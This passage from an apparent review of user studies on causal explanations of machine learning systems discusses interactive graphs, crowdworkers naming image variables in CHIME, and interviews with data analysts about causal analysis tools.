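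Interactive graphs let people ask their own "what if?" questions, which both the ten non-experts and the insurance participants wanted to do. They also let researchers record what people try, such as the wasted changes in the housing task. No study here compared an interactive graph with a fixed copy, so it is unclear how much the interaction itself helps.

Someone also has to name the variables. In *CHIME* (2022), Biswas, Corti and colleagues had online workers name them for images. An attribution method highlights the parts of a picture that matter most to a classifier, and the workers name what they see there. Causal discovery then connects the names to the prediction. This could reveal, for instance, that a classifier calls a bathroom a kitchen because of a large white sink. Ordinary people's words should be easier for other people to understand than a researcher's, but Biswas and colleagues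 didn't test this. They evaluated the explanations for fidelity, coherence and accuracy.

### Practitioners

There seem to be no published interview studies with people who use causal explanations of a learned system in their daily work. The closest are interviews that designers held before building a tool. *A Visual Analytics Approach for Exploratory Causal Analysis* (2020) reports such interviews with five data analysts at a technology company. Three worked in marketing and were interested in adopting causal analysis, while the other two had developed and applied causal models for more than three years.

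*VISPUR* (2023) describes interviews with a social worker, a trading analyst and a designer of educational systems, who all worked with data but were not experts in causality. All three had seen associations that seemed paradoxical, like the customers who report bugs and renew more often, but had no tool for testing their suspicions about the cause. The interviews show a need for causal tools, but not whether analysts would read them correctly or still use them a year later.

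*A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* (2026) gives its models the correct causal graph and also leaves to future research the question of how different users understand and apply such models. In a bank, those users would include loan officers who have to explain refusals, possibly with a graph that is partly wrong.
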